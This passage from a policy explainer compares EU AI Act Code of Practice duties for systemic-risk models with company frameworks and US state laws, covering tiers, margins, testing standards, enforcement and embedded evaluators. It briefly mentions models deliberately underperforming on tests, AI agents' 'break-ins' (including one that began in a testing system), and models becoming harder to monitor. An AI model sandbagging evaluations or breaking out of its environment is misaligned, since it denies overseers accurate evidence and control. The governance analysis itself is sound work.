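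The company must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's thresholds don't require this step, although Anthropic's recent reports do give a level of risk in words. Suppose 200 gangs a year would try the payroll attack, the chatbot raises each gang's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and a successful attack costs €20 million. The extra damage is

200 × (0.015 − 0.01) × €20 million = €20 million a year

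Testing the model helps estimate only the rise from 1% to 1.5%. The number of gangs comes from crime statistics and guesswork, and if it were 2,000, the answer would be ten times as large. Under the Code, a company may give a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, provided it used state-of-the-art methods to reach that rating.

### Tiers, margins and the decision to release

The Code follows company practice most closely in its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the company sets its own systemic risk tiers, which amount to capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may add propensities or risk estimates to a tier, but it can define its tiers by capabilities alone even if it has collected evidence about what the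 model tends to do. Its final decision must take the other evidence into account, though the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives examples of tiers. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. For biological and chemical weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on proxy tests as three 2025 models (including Claude Opus 4) whose developers had already taken precautions. METR begins the section on manipulation by reminding the developer to define a measurable tier. It notes that the Code does not prescribe any of the example tiers.

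The company must also leave a safety margin, which few company policies spell out. The Code lists the uncertainties this margin must cover but doesn't set its size. Suppose the chatbot solves 38% of the eight-hour challenges and the tier starts at 50%. The company adds 6 points for better prompts than its testers found and 8 points for improvements after release. The total is 52%, so the company should treat the chatbot as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for safeguards being weaker than expected. If filters that seemed to stop 99% of dangerous requests really stop 95%, five times as many get through.

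The company writes its own definition of "acceptable" risk, but if it finds the risks unacceptable, it must not go ahead with development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This requirement is firmer than Anthropic's current policy, under which Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations.

A company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases the model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents the company from picking only flattering examples. The company may not redact anything unless national security law requires it. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. It can also let a company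 acting in good faith submit the full version up to 15 business days late.

After release, the company must keep gathering information about how people use the model and what goes wrong. It must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company should normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

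### How good the tests have to be

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the evaluations themselves:

- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Elicitation.** Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the relevant scenario, and the tools that real users are likely to have. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
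- **Access.** Testers should get the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its internal signals and a version without safeguards.
- **People.** A team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the field. A relevant PhD or three years of relevant work are examples of suitable qualifications.
- **Rigour.** Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results, which must also be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Large enough samples and adequate statistical power are among the signs of quality.

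Some current practice would probably fall short of these standards. A laboratory trial with 40 volunteers would usually be too small. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after four days, although it may have continued testing afterwards. OpenAI released that model 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, would take up more than a third of that gap. The Code gives the 20 days as an example, and a developer on that schedule has a strong commercial reason not to treat them as a minimum.

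Outside evaluators must also evaluate the model, with the same access, time and resources that the company's own team would need. There are two exceptions. One is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. The other applies if the company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It can then go ahead without outside evaluators but must allow for the extra uncertainty. This could happen fairly often, since few organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

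### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

To use this exemption, a company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model must not create any materially different scenario for that risk. It must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company must have no other reason to expect more risk. If the model qualifies, the company can skip outside evaluation of that risk before and after release. A model that qualifies for every risk also needs no six-monthly updates.

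The exemption saves effort when a company releases a cheaper version of a model it has already assessed, but it has two weaknesses. First, a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's process, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, once an exempt model has completed the rest of the cycle, it can serve as the reference for the next model. If each new model scored one point higher than the last, and the company treated each increase as negligible, the eighth would score eight points above the original without any outside evaluator having tested it.

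The rules also favour established developers. A company must know its reference model well, and the Code presumes this only when the model is the company's own or the company has its parameters and other necessary information. Anthropic could compare a small new model with Claude Opus 4. The newcomer with the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP chatbot has no older model of its own to compare with, and an open-weight model may not come with enough documentation. The newcomer may therefore have to find outside evaluators for a model no more dangerous than one Anthropic could release without them.

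### What California and New York require instead

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use third parties to check their work, and manage the risks of using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

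The law doesn't set a minimum testing period or a standard for elicitation, and the developer can report that no outsiders were involved. It can also change its framework, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains why. The law allows changes like Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which dropped its old promise about unsafe models. But a developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks, or follow a policy other than the one it published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

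New York's amended act will impose most of the same duties from January 2027. It gives an office in the state's Department of Financial Services a supervisory role and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

The public sees more in California than in Europe. The Code requires a company to publish summaries only as far as they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, while the AI Office receives nearly everything. California also deals more directly with models that a company does not release, because large frontier developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act explicitly includes development among its triggers, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws begin at deployment.

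### One chatbot under both approaches

The chatbot trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's compute threshold but, in this example, below every capability threshold in its developer's policy, which resembles OpenAI's.

| Question | EU law and the Code | Company safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model get special treatment? | Yes, unless the company successfully contests the presumption | No, once tests show that it is below the thresholds |
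| Which harms must the company assess? | The four specified risks and any others it identifies as systemic | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
| What must it estimate? | Capabilities, and the probability and severity of harm | Capabilities |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, unless an exception applies | Only if the company chooses |
| What safeguards does it need? | Enough to keep the risks acceptable | None of those tied to a threshold |
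| Who sees the evidence? | The AI Office, almost unredacted | Whoever reads what the company publishes |
| What happens after release? | Monitoring and updated reports | More tests if the model becomes much more capable |

The EU duties are lighter in practice than the table suggests, because the Code lets companies match their effort to the risk. The Code also exempts a model from its rules on protection against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. The compute threshold is still under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Under California law, the chatbot isn't a frontier model, because it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

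Suppose another company distils a small model from a much stronger one, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is mediocre at most things but very good at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it clearly reaches OpenAI's High level in biology. Under a policy like OpenAI's, the company would have to protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

In practice, EU law would cover this model only if officials found out about it and designated it. California's law and New York's amended act don't cover it, because its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the company has no safety policy, none of these frontier-model rules requires the company to test whether the model can help with biological weapons before releasing it.

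In the first case, a company spends some money and time, and may produce useful evidence about a harmless model. In the second, a dangerous model could reach the market unchecked. To reduce that danger, a regulator could require a cheap biology and hacking test for every model above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, and require the full cycle only for those that score high on it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

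The Commission has escalating enforcement powers over providers. Its AI Office can request documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require corrective measures under Article 93, up to removal from the market. Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

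The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies received requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, so the figure of 30 isn't a count of companies with systemic-risk models.

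Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the safety questions were about how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request and then fine it for failing to respond. Stan notes that refusing a request can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be safe.

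The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists what the Commission asked both companies in November: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

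*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both report that lawyers question how far the Act applies to models still in testing. Huxiu traces the problem to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for the safety unit, along with much faster hiring and higher pay for technical specialists. Partly to make up for this, the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. The Office may need that channel to learn of incidents. 高 reports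 that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office can't test every model itself, so it matters a lot who the outside evaluators are. The Code requires them to be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. In July 2026, the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The AI Office published its current views that October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

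Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders much more access than a normal pre-release test involves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR and compared them to the examiners that supervisors station inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations.

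| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Independent evaluators under the Code, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | An "adequate number" |
| Access | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | The best released version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The company can't normally delay findings for more than 30 business days |

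Anthropic's terms seem to give METR more freedom, but they apply only to METR, and Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI spreads the work among organisations with different specialities, which makes it less likely that they will all miss the same problem. But these organisations work within agreed scopes, so they could miss a problem that lies just outside them. The July break-in, for example, began in the testing system, which an assessor hired to study a finished model might never have examined.

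Both arrangements are voluntary, so a company can change its mind about giving access. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, days before the company's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators. She also reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would take the choice of evaluator away from the company.

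The AI Office has scheduled an online workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, the Office asks whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, and whether a report should indicate what the company removed. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and cooling-off periods. Evaluators who work for months with a company's staff, on its computers, learn things that no outside test would reveal, but they also come to depend on the company for their access. Rotation and cooling-off periods would help with that dependence.

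### Whose definitions does the AI Office enforce?

Martino Lena objects that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little control over, because companies decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and can present these judgements as technical ones. Her examples include OpenAI's decision to count refusals as correct answers when it tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology. She considers that choice defensible, but points out that nothing obliges OpenAI to present it as a choice. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups similarly complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They say the EU therefore needs the capacity to verify providers' compute figures and test results.

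The Code partly addresses this by requiring a signatory to justify its tiers, explain how they keep risks acceptable, and describe in its Model Report how it scored each evaluation. OpenAI would therefore have to include its treatment of refusals in its report to the AI Office, even if it called this a technical detail. The Commission can also run its own evaluation if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to help.

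The AI Office's power to evaluate models is more useful for checking a company's measurements than for checking its definitions. The chatbot's developer set the tier at solving 50% of hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours, and its own tests gave 38%. If the AI Office tried harder and got 56%, the company would have failed by its own standard. But suppose the company had set the tier at 50% of forty-hour challenges, and the chatbot solved 5% of them. The AI Office could repeat the test, also get 5%, and have no measurement error to correct. It would have to argue that the tier itself is wrong, for example because an eight-hour attack is enough to shut down a payroll company.

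Officials would have some basis for that argument. They receive every signatory's framework unredacted, so a company that used forty hours when five others used eight would stand out, and the Code requires frameworks to be state of the art. To make such comparisons easier, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make value judgements. Companies would have to record what they decided at each point and why, but could still decide as they liked.

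Comparing companies would not help if they all relaxed their tiers together, as competition might encourage them to do. The AI Office would then have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit. Up to the end of November, the Commission was reported only to have asked companies questions, and the open letter was still urging it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Its first rejection of a company's justification for a tier will show much more about its control over these definitions than more questions would.
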